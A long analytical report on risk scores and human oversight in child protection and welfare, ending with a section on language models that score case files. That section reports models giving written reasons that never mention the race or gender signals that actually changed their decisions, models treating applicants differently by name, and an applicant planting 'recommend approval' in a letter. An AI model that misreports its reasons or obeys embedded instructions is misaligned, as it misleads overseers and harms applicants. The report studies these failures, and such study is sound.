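The drawback is that a person's treatment then depends on staffing and on everyone else's scores. If the benefits agency can investigate only 100 applications instead of 150, the 50 people ranked 101st to 150th avoid investigation, although nothing about them has changed. If it hires staff and investigates 300, it may reach people with a 10% chance of an error. It would then be acting as if a missed error were nine times as bad as a wrong flag, even if nobody at the agency had changed their mind about either harm.

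In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyse the same mechanism for public services, where a high rank brings help. Suppose 1,000 people apply for housing, half from group X and half from group Y. Officials put 100 in the high-need category (80 from X and 20 from Y), 300 in the medium-need category (150 from each group) and the rest in the low-need category. They house the neediest category first and draw lots in the category where places run out.

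| Places | Share of X housed | Share of Y housed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46% | 34% | 12 points | 1.4 |
| 200 | 26% | 14% | 12 points | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 4.0 |

A city that reported only the difference between the groups' chances would show no effect from the cuts, even though the chances of Y's members would fall from three quarters of X's to one quarter. Moon and Guha show that the relative gap can grow without limit as resources shrink. They compare this rule with one that gives each category a fixed share of the budget. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, a cut from 200 places to 100 halves everybody's chances and leaves the ratio between the groups at about 1.8. But with 100 places, half of the high-need applicants get no home while 20 low-need applicants get one, which is hard to justify if the categories are accurate.

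An agency can use both kinds of cut-off to decide whom to investigate. It sets a minimum probability based on the harms, then works down the list from the highest risk until it reaches that minimum or the limit of its staff. Even with staff to spare, it has no reason to investigate people below the minimum.

Allegheny County took another approach with the first version of its child-protection tool, setting the cut-off for "mandatory" investigation to catch as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. That aim alone does not determine a cut-off, because investigating every report would catch all of them. Only 18 of the reports came more than 50 days before the injury or death, so the county could have prevented few of these events. The county's Department of Human Services reports that 24% of all referrals fell above the cut-off and that 22.3% of those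 led to a child's placement in care within two years. If all the other investigations count as needless, the county was treating a missed case as at least 3.5 times as bad as a needless investigation. The county could object that an investigation can also lead to useful services for a family whose children stay at home.

### What the screener sees

Allegheny's call screeners see a score from 1 to 20, not the probability that the tool estimates for a child. The score only ranks the child against records from 2010 to 2014, so a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10. The ACLU notes that fewer than half of the children with the top score are removed from home.

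Word labels can mislead in the same way. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 1.8% of referrals labelled "low" under version 1 led to a placement within two years, compared with 4.4% of those labelled "medium" and 8.9% of those labelled "high". Few people who read "high" would guess that it meant about one chance in eleven. Labels do help a busy screener see which families stand out, and 9% alone might look too small to worry about, so there is a case for showing the rank and the probability together.

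The county also had to decide how to show the scores for a family with several children. In a hypothetical example from the ACLU audit, children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the caller's allegation concerns the youngest.

| What the screener could see | Result for this family |
|---|---|
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 |
| The highest score | 18 |
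| The county's label | "High-Risk Protocol", with no number |

The label appears when the highest score is at least 18 and the referral includes a child under 16. County documents disagree about whether a 16-year-old counts. Different children can meet the two conditions. For example, the label would appear if a 17-year-old scored 18 and another child in the referral was under 16.

There is a good reason to use the highest score. County staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the tool existed, and danger to a 15-year-old is a reason to visit even if the caller was worried about a 5-year-old. But a screener who sees only the label cannot tell which child's score produced it, or that the other two children have low scores.

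Using the highest score in a household also makes large families look riskier. Each score covers 5% of the records, so about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a household of three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of including at least one such child. The real figure is lower because siblings share parents and records, so their scores are correlated. Rittenhouse and colleagues found an average of 2.27 children per referral, which would give at most about 31% under independence. The county's own figure for high-risk referrals was 24%.

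When the auditors applied the county's household rule to its data, it labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of others. Individual scores were distributed similarly in the two groups, except at 1 and 20. Family size does not explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children. The audit cannot show whether children in Black households were in more danger, but there is reason to doubt it, because the developers found that a high-risk flag was a weaker sign of later injury for Black children.

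### What happens if nobody objects

A label matters more if the software also fills in the decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe three arrangements that the county used side by side in 2019:

| Family | What the software does | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Sets the decision to "investigate"; a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons | 24% |
| Low risk | Recommends closing the referral without an investigation | 4% |
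| All others | Shows the score on a bar from green to red, with no recommendation | 72% |

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the county chose defaults that supervisors could override because it worried the score would have too much power. Staff investigated only 61% of the version 1 referrals marked "mandatory", and the county was considering a stronger default.

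Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that a screener can investigate a low-risk family without a supervisor's approval, but needs that approval and a written explanation to leave a high-risk family alone. The extra work required to override the high-risk default favours investigation in doubtful cases, much as a lower cut-off would. The county may want this, given how bad a missed case can be, but then the default and the cut-off both guard against the same error and should be considered together.

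Officials can also change a default without changing the model. At first, the low-risk rule required a highest score below 11 and no child under 12. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as 7, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. An only child aged 8 with a score of 12 would have received no recommendation under the first rule, but a recommendation against investigating under the later one. Officials also need a rule for families without a score. In April 2017 these families made up about 10% of referrals, mostly because the county held little information about them, and staff handled their cases as they had before.

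Defaults can make decisions more even. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed mainly because of changes in high-risk referrals, where the default applies. In an earlier version of their study, summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. This is compatible with the audit, because staff came to treat Black and white families with the same high score more alike, while the label was still applied to a larger share of Black families.

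### Testing children, deciding about households

The developers mostly tested the tool on individual children, checking whether a child with a high score was later removed from home. The county uses it to decide about households, where the error rates differ. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of children who will stay at home, and its errors for siblings are independent, a family of three such children has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a family of five has a 41% chance.

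Flagging a household when any child is flagged also raises the share of true cases caught, partly because a wrong flag on a sibling counts as a success for the household. If the tool flags 55% of children who will be removed, a family with one such child and two siblings who will not be removed has a 64% chance of being flagged. When the ACLU auditors measured performance in ways closer to actual use, they sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial gaps than in the child-level tests.

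The test of version 1 had a second problem. The developers had put each child's records in either the training data or the test data, but had allowed siblings to be split between the two, so the model was partly tested on families it had already learned from. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that this made the published AUC, about 0.77 to 0.78, too high, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services later reported 0.70. For version 2, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same dataset.

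### Checking each choice

To check the cut-off, the agency can investigate a random sample of recent cases that scored close to it and count how many were true. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 56% from 9%. The agency should then convert the cut-off into a ratio of harms and ask the responsible officials whether they accept that ratio. If staff capacity sets the cut-off, analysts can rerun last year's list with half the staff and with twice the staff, then report who would be newly flagged or no longer flagged, and both the differences and the ratios between groups.

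To test the display, the agency can show screeners some scores and labels and ask how many families out of 100 they would expect to have the predicted outcome. If they answer 80 and the records show 22, the display needs changing. Analysts should apply each possible household rule to the same past referrals and compare the results by ethnicity among families of the same size. Accuracy tests should use the household as the unit if staff make decisions about households, and should also record whether the flag concerned the right child.

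The default needs a separate test, because a good model can be paired with a bad default. In Allegheny, families whose highest scores are 17 and 18 have similar predicted risks, but only those with an 18 can get the high-risk default. Analysts can compare investigation rates at 16, 17 and 18 among families with children of similar ages. If the rate rises by 2 percentage points from 16 to 17 but by 20 points from 17 to 18, most of the second rise probably comes from the label and the default.

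## How staff use and manage the system

A default takes effect only if nobody objects, and staff in Allegheny County often objected. Whether their objections help depends on how managers organise the work around the score, which managers continue to decide for as long as the system runs.

| What managers decide | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score, and when | Staff adopt the score instead of forming a view | Staff nearly always change their first judgement to match the score |
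| Who may override, and with what record | Review becomes a signature | Override rates near zero, or the same reason on every form |
| Training | Staff misunderstand what the score predicts | Wrong answers on practice cases |
| Caseload | Nobody has time to check | Fewer overrides on busy days |
| Feedback on outcomes | Staff never learn whether they were right | Experienced staff do no better than new ones |
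| Monitoring and retraining | The model no longer fits the cases, or learns from its own effects | A drift in how many people the system flags |
| When to stop | Nobody has the authority, or a fallback | Bad figures in one report after another, and no action |

### When staff see the score

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny's call screeners gather information about a referral, assess the danger and make a recommendation before they run the tool. The supervisor who makes the final decision receives the recommendation and the score together, so only the screener has a chance to judge the case independently.

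According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the investigator who later visits the family works in a different office from the screeners and never sees the score. An investigator who knew a family had scored 20 might worry more about an untidy kitchen. If that led to more removals, the tool would look more accurate than it is, because the score would have helped cause the outcome it predicts.

Managers can use this order of events to measure how much the score influences staff. Suppose screeners record a recommendation on 1,000 referrals before they see the score, and the score points the other way in 200 of them. If staff switch in 190 of the 200, they are deferring to the tool. If they switch in five, the county is paying for a tool that changes almost nothing. If the number is in between, the manager has to find out whether the switches were improvements. This measurement works only if the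 software locks the first recommendation, since a screener who can edit it afterwards may change it to match the score.

Staff can use a score and still consider other information. *Better Together?*, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, describes a field experiment that randomised whether child protection staff could see a risk score. The paper reports that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. The pattern of results suggests that the score let screeners concentrate on other parts of the allegation.

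### Reading an override rate

Caseworkers at the invented benefits agency receive 150 flagged applications, 60 of which contain errors. If they reviewed perfectly, they would clear the other 90, an override rate of 60%. An override rate near zero would mean they were sending nearly all 90 honest applicants on to investigators. If almost all the flags were right, a rate that low would be good news, so a manager cannot interpret the override rate without knowing the false discovery rate.

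The agency can find out more by having a second team examine the same files without seeing what the first team decided. Suppose this is the result:

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker upheld the flag | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| Caseworker overrode the flag | 5 | 40 | 45 |

Staff overrode 45 of the 150 flags, a rate of 30%. Forty of those overrides correctly spared honest applicants an investigation, and the other 5 let errors through. If a missed error is *w* times as bad as a wrong flag, the review reduces harm when 5*w* < 40, or *w* < 8. But 50 honest applicants still went on to an investigation, which can't be seen from the override rate alone.

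Managers also need to know whom the overrides favour. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the official who chooses a system to serve a social goal from the caseworkers who decide about individuals. Its example is an employment service whose software recommends jobseekers for training. If caseworkers can override the software without limit, the official has no control over whether the service meets the goal. Limiting overrides may not restore that control. In an experiment on a standard dataset, the researchers found that reviewers could change the results substantially even when they could depart from only a small share of the recommendations.

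Caseworkers can create a gap between women and men even when they follow most of the software's recommendations. Suppose the software considers 1,000 jobseekers and recommends 100 women and 100 men for training, and caseworkers may change 5% of the 1,000 decisions, or 50. If they take places from 25 women and give them to 25 men, 75 women and 125 men get training, although caseworkers followed 95% of the recommendations. Each caseworker may have changed only one or two decisions and noticed no pattern.

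A one-sided pattern is a reason to ask questions before tightening the rules. The caseworkers may be prejudiced, or they may know that the course clashes with school hours and that many of the women turned it down. Managers can tell these explanations apart only if staff record why they departed from the recommendation. A short list of reasons with space for a sentence is probably enough. If most entries say "other" or repeat one phrase, the record is no longer useful.

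### Overrides in Allegheny

For a period, a software fault caused Allegheny's tool to show screeners some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared how screeners responded to these scores and to correct ones. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow a score that was wrong.

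This is good evidence that the screeners were not simply obeying the tool. They could compare the score with the allegation and the family's records. But the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, and the incorrect scores were generally close to the correct ones, so the episode is weaker evidence of how screeners respond to large errors. It also provides little evidence of whether they can detect bias in the records. A screener may notice that a score is too low for a family with a long history of reports, but that history looks the same on the screen whether or not the reports were fair.

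Managers can test, before a fault occurs, whether staff check the system's scores. They can give staff a set of closed cases, replace some scores with wrong ones, and compare how often staff follow the right and wrong scores. If staff follow both equally often, they are not checking. The exercise has to use closed cases because a false score on a live referral could leave a child in danger.

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions on referrals from August 2016 to July 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had made those decisions automatically. They also observed and interviewed screeners. Under the automatic policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners looked at the whole referral and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's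 limitations.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended to use the tool without people. That is true, but the comparison still helps show what the people contribute. Cheng and colleagues found that staff narrowed the gap the tool would have produced, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the gap staff had produced. Both findings can be true, as an invented example with 100 Black and 100 white families shows. Suppose 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores.

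| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone: every high score and nobody else | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff alone: 80% of high-scoring Black families, 60% of high-scoring white families, 25% of all others | 32 + 15 = 47 | 12 + 20 = 32 | 15 |
| Staff with a default: 75% of all high-scoring families, 25% of all others | 30 + 15 = 45 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 10 |

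The default makes staff treat families with the same high score alike, and staff investigate some low-scoring families for reasons the tool lacks.

A smaller gap does not prove that decisions are better, because one group may need more help. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but that staff were trying to achieve something different. Screeners told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they looked mainly at the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child was likely to be safe. Predicting removal within two years is a different task, so some overrides that look like errors in the data may be sensible judgments about safety.

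### Before and after the launch

Rittenhouse and colleagues measured the tool's effect in practice using 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. After the launch, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points.

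The method assumes that without the tool, investigation rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel. The researchers found no consistent earlier trend in the gap that would explain the fall. For removals from home, they also used a comparison group of reports that state law requires to be investigated whatever their score. If another reform had narrowed the gap throughout the county, it should have done so among these reports too. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%, relative to the comparison group. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to practically no change.

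The tool also seems to have made the racial gaps in screeners' decisions more alike. The researchers compared 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the launch. A few had very large gaps beforehand, but the gaps varied much less afterwards. Missed cases, in which staff closed a referral and a child was removed within six months, fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

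However, staff also investigated more families among the highest-scoring referrals whose children were not then removed. The researchers argue that avoiding missed cases matters more, and that some of these families received useful services. That is plausible, but it relies on removal as the measure of danger, and removal is also what the tool is designed to predict. An earlier evaluation for the county was less favourable. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that accuracy improved for the children whom staff investigated but may have fallen slightly for the others, and that the racial gap in accuracy may have widened. That evaluation covered a much shorter period, so it could have missed real effects or caught only the early ones.

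Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose that they still work with the county. Their involvement is a reason for other researchers to replicate the study, though the paper reports its weaker results openly. A more basic limit is that the study compares the tool with the county's earlier practice, in which screeners had the same records but little guidance on how to use them. Any consistent rule, such as a one-page checklist with the same default, might have produced some of the improvement. The study also does not show whether a tool without the variables the auditors contested would have done as well.

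In its yearly figures, the overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, while the improvement among high-risk referrals lasted. County managers who evaluated only the first year would have reported a success and missed the rebound.

### Training, and an experiment with fairness explanations

Staff can also learn about a tool's biases while they work. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans with no expertise in parole. Participants read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant parole, sometimes alone, sometimes with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and sometimes with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers report that decisions were significantly fairer with the chart than without AI.

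A problem with this result is that each participant made only 8 decisions alone, but 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured bias as the absolute difference between how a participant treated two groups, and chance alone tends to make that difference larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tossed a coin for every prisoner would have no bias, but would seldom deny parole to exactly equal numbers of Black and white prisoners. The last column of the table gives the average gap that coin tosses would produce.

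| Condition | Decisions | Average racial gap in parole denials | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With a recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With a recommendation and a chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The coin reproduces nearly all the improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter, but the close match makes that hard to accept. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the charts reduced bias. Repeating it with 32 decisions in every condition would be an easy way to establish whether they did.

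The experiment's other results do not depend on that comparison. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants rated the version with the chart as the hardest to use, and even after an introductory video they correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60%. A manager who plans to add such charts should first test whether staff can read them. Managers should also test what staff learn from ordinary training. A quiz on ten closed cases shows this better than an attendance list, especially if it includes questions about what outcome the score predicts and over what period.

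### Caseload, feedback and drift

Reviewers need enough time to check each file properly. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, the agency's 150 flagged files need 100 hours. A manager who assigns them all to one caseworker for a 37-hour week allows about 15 minutes per file, even if the policy requires careful review. The effect of time pressure should be visible in the override records. If caseworkers override 30% of flags in quiet weeks and 8% in busy ones, and the files are similar, the difference comes from the workload.

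Staff also need to know how their decisions turned out. Before the tool arrived, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after an investigation or a decision not to investigate, though Rittenhouse and colleagues mention rare exceptions in which a child died or nearly died. Besides being rare, this feedback covers only one kind of mistake. A screener who hears about children in danger but never about needless investigations has reason to investigate more. A monthly summary could report how many of the families left alone were later the subject of a serious report, and how many investigations found nothing.

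Staff need to monitor the system itself because the conditions it operates in change. If the agency receives 1,000 applications a month and flags about 15%, the number of flags will usually vary between 127 and 173 by chance alone. If the system flags 210 applications in a month, staff should find out why. Applicants' circumstances may have changed, or an office may have started to record missing payslips differently. These causes need different remedies, so staff should check the inputs before changing the cut-off. Allegheny, for example, changed its model in January 2019 because the data available to it had changed.

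Retraining can correct drift, but it can also train the model on records shaped by its own earlier scores. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 applicants and 100 errors. The old model gave higher scores to the north, so the agency checked a random 80% of applications there and a random 20% in the south, and found 80 errors in the north and 20 in the south. If analysts treat every unchecked application as correct, the new model will rate the north as four times as risky, and the agency will check it even more. Analysts could avoid this mistake by using only the checked applications, which have an error rate of 10% in both districts. In practice, though, the agency checks the applications that the model scores as riskiest, and these don't represent the rest of the district. The agency should therefore also check a small random sample every month and keep it for testing and retraining.

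Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a pilot, but many systems have no agreed criterion for stopping. A stopping rule needs a threshold, a named official and a fallback. The benefits agency could decide that if more than 70% of flags turn out wrong in each of two consecutive months, the head of operations will switch the model off and return to random checks. If the model produces 150 flags a month and 60% are usually wrong, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so chance alone would almost never trigger the rule. The fallback matters because staff who have no other way to choose cases will keep using a model they distrust.

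### The Universal Credit test

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check claims at risk of being incorrect, which can mean overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. The department says staff will make all the decisions.

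Even if staff decide the outcome of each review, a model that helps choose which claims to review has already affected the claimants. Those it selects have to go through a review that others avoid, including people whose claims turn out to be in order. The caseworker can correct the finding at the end, but by then the claimant has spent time on the review and worried about it.

Outsiders have little information for judging how the department uses such models. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures, but said that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That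 wording would still allow a model to select claims for a general review, even if some reviews uncover fraud.

An older model checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official, reports that over three years staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk. This directly saved less than £5 million, or under about £715 per request. The letter does not give the number of flagged requests that staff approved, so readers cannot calculate how often staff overrode the model. The rate would be 7% if the model flagged 7,500 requests and 80% if it flagged 35,000.

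The department also cannot say how much fraud the model misses, because it has no programme of random checks on advances. Schofield estimates that fraud in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024/25, a range too wide to show whether the model makes a difference. In the new test, the department could also review some claims chosen at random. It could then report how many errors each method finds, in both directions and for each group of claimants, before deciding whether to expand the model.

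### Whether oversight rules protect people

A department's claim that staff make the decisions affects claimants' legal rights as well as public confidence. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the British safeguards for solely automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the result. Huq turns instead to the Tameside duty, a rule of public law that officials must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide. The duty applies whether or not officials used software, but a claimant normally has to go to court to enforce it.

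Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, made a broader case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting a tool's mistakes and correcting its biases. He concluded that requiring their oversight makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safe, lets agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise justify, and makes it easier to blame front-line staff for the results.

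Green wants to keep people in these decisions, but he wants the agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Allegheny is the best evidence against Green's claim about what people can do. Its screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and their decisions were less unequal than the tool's would have been. But they had the caller's allegation, access to the records and authority to disagree. Elsewhere, human review has made decisions worse. Cheng and colleagues describe Albright's 2019 study of bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges departed from a tool's recommendations and made decisions that were more racially unequal than both the recommendations and their own earlier decisions. Whether oversight works thus depends on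 the setting, which supports Green's demand for evidence about each proposed arrangement more than his general pessimism.

A harder objection is that the evidence Green asks for may not exist before launch. Laboratory studies with volunteers are a poor guide to how busy caseworkers would use a tool, and it took years of real decisions to learn what Allegheny's tool had changed. An agency that must prove everything in advance may keep its old process, and in Amsterdam's tests unaided caseworkers were biased too. Temporary permission would meet much of this objection. The agency could use the tool on a randomly chosen share of its cases and publish override rates, along with outcomes for cases handled with and without the tool. The permission would expire on a fixed date unless the results justified renewing it.

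## Systems that decide with a language model

An agency can give a whole case file to a general language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a score or a recommendation instead of fitting a model to its own past cases. Recruitment platforms already use such models to screen applicants, according to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025).

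A language model reads free text, so nobody has to choose variables for the system. It could use a caller's own account of what is wrong, which the developers of one county's child-protection tool had to leave out. But the agency also can't remove ethnicity by deleting a column, because other details in the text can suggest it. Karvonen and Marks added one line about membership of a college's alumni group to anonymised résumés. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

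With a language model, the agency describes what it wants in written instructions instead of choosing a target variable in the data. The instructions usually include a rubric that lists the criteria and their weights. A score of 80 from such a system can't be read as a probability until someone compares the scores with outcomes.

### One applicant, two rubrics

Suppose the invented benefits agency also makes emergency payments. A language model scores each request from 0 to 10 on three criteria, and the agency pays if the weighted total is at least 6. One applicant faces eviction in nine days, knows nobody who could lend them money and has no income to cover next month's rent.

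| Criterion | Mark | Weight in rubric A | Weight in rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9 | 50% | 20% |
| Lack of other help | 8 | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that one payment solves the problem | 3 | 20% | 60% |
| Weighted total | | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Result | | Payment | Refusal |

Rubric A suits an agency that wants to keep people housed this month, and rubric B suits one that wants lasting benefits from a small budget. Both rubrics are defensible, and the model gave the same marks each time.

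The agency also decides what goes into the file. If it includes old caseworker notes, the model will read remarks like the one about someone's clothes in Rotterdam's records. The model also tends to imitate sample cases in the instructions. If every sample applicant without a job gets a 3 on the last criterion, real applicants without jobs will probably get low marks as well.

Someone has to decide what to do when the model gives different answers about the same applicant. Suppose it recommends payment for a borderline applicant 60% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. The applicant's chance of a payment is 60% if the agency asks once and 68% if it asks five times and follows the majority. The chance is 8% if all five answers must favour payment, and 99% if one is enough. A programmer might choose between these rules in a minute, but the choice affects who gets paid,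 just as a cut-off does.

### When the instructions leave something out

The rubrics above do not mention whether the applicant is to blame for the crisis, but a language model may consider blame anyway. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The claimant's name and the cause of the hardship varied across the appeals. In one task, the models divided $10,000 among several claimants. The prompts were short and described the task and the answer format.

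On average, claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than those who had made a risky choice, such as quitting a job. Those who had made a risky choice got $691 more than claimants with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Claimants with a stigmatised cause got $795 more if they said they were doing something about it. The average gap between white claimants and other groups was far smaller. It was $121 even in the version of the test that hid its purpose.

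Many people would judge blame similarly, and Lukk did not ask human reviewers to divide the same money, so the study cannot show that the models were harsher than staff would be. But an agency that never discussed blame could end up with a policy on it from the model's training. Managers should decide whether blame counts, write down the decision, and check that the scores follow it.

### Names, company descriptions and list order

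Checking is necessary because a clear instruction can fail. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, with names changed to signal race and gender, and asked them to decide whom to interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With simple prompts, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta taken from its careers pages. With that description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Deleting the description's phrases about diversity made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps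 reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Newer models did better in a larger test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The files concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and differed only in the applicant's name. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black and white applicants' chances differed by 0.2 percentage points.

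This is encouraging, but the prompts were minimal and included no company description, so the study cannot show whether newer models still have the weakness that Karvonen and Marks found. It also found that the order in which candidates were listed, which has nothing to do with merit, affected their ranking. When a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average, an effect about as large as any demographic effect or larger. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically would repeatedly give a small advantage to people whose names come early in the alphabet.

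A model may also treat groups differently depending on whether it rates people one at a time or ranks them against each other. In Lukk's tests, models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white ones when they saw one appeal at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when they ranked several appeals together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal, though their lending and triage tests were not precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as small as Lukk's. A deployer should therefore test a model in the format it will use, even if the model has passed in another.

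### How much the choice of model matters

Agencies may also use language models to label text for their own evaluations. Suppose the benefits agency has a model mark case notes as "cooperative" or "uncooperative" and then reports that the two groups of claimants do not differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how far such conclusions can be trusted in social science. They used 18 models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

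Even the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Most often the models missed a real difference, which would make an unfair agency look fair. Someone could also have made an effect look significant for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed by choosing among the models and prompts.

Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error, and no style of prompt is reliably safer. But each wording produces slightly different labels, so someone who tries enough of them will find one that gives the desired answer. Labelling data for research differs from making decisions about people, but the same remedies apply. An agency can commit to a model and a prompt before it sees any results, and have staff label some of the files themselves. In the study, 100 human labels alone produced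 false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

### What the model's developer decides

A deployer that picks a model also accepts the training choices of the company that built it. Some companies publish the principles they train towards. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to treat the deployer, which it calls the operator, much like a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but be more reluctant the more harm the instruction could do.

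Anthropic also tells Claude never to help a deployer discriminate illegally against users. This rule doesn't cover a benefits applicant whose file a caseworker uploads, because a user is someone who talks to Claude. Under other passages that do cover the applicant, Claude should refuse to act illegally or cause serious harm to others, and should weigh "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among more than a dozen values, which Anthropic lists in no particular order. Claude should therefore refuse an instruction to reject everyone of one ethnicity. It would accept either Rubric A or Rubric B, because Anthropic's document is too general to specify what an emergency payment is for.

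Anthropic says Claude should treat instructions inside a document as information, so an applicant should gain nothing by adding "recommend approval" to a letter. The agency can easily check this by adding such a line to some closed files.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a small set of hard rules, such as those against catastrophic harm or breaking the law, binds everyone, and most of the rest are defaults that businesses and users can change. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document, and it keeps revising it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) dates the latest revision to August 2026. Deployers still have to choose the goal, the rubric, the cut-off and the measure of fairness, and they have to test what the model does, since published principles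 describe only what its developer intends.

### Why stated reasons may not explain a decision

Unlike a risk score, a language model can write a paragraph of reasons for every decision. Karvonen and Marks examined these reasons in a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when only the race or gender signal changed, but the model's written reasoning for these résumés never mentioned race or gender.

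The model generates its reasons as text, just as it generates the decision, and most résumés contain plausible grounds for either answer. The reasoning might emphasize six years of experience when a résumé has one name on it, and a missing certificate when the same résumé has another. Both facts are in the file, so a reviewer who sees only one version has no reason to be suspicious. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more informative on problems that a model cannot solve without working through the steps, but a model can screen résumés without doing so.

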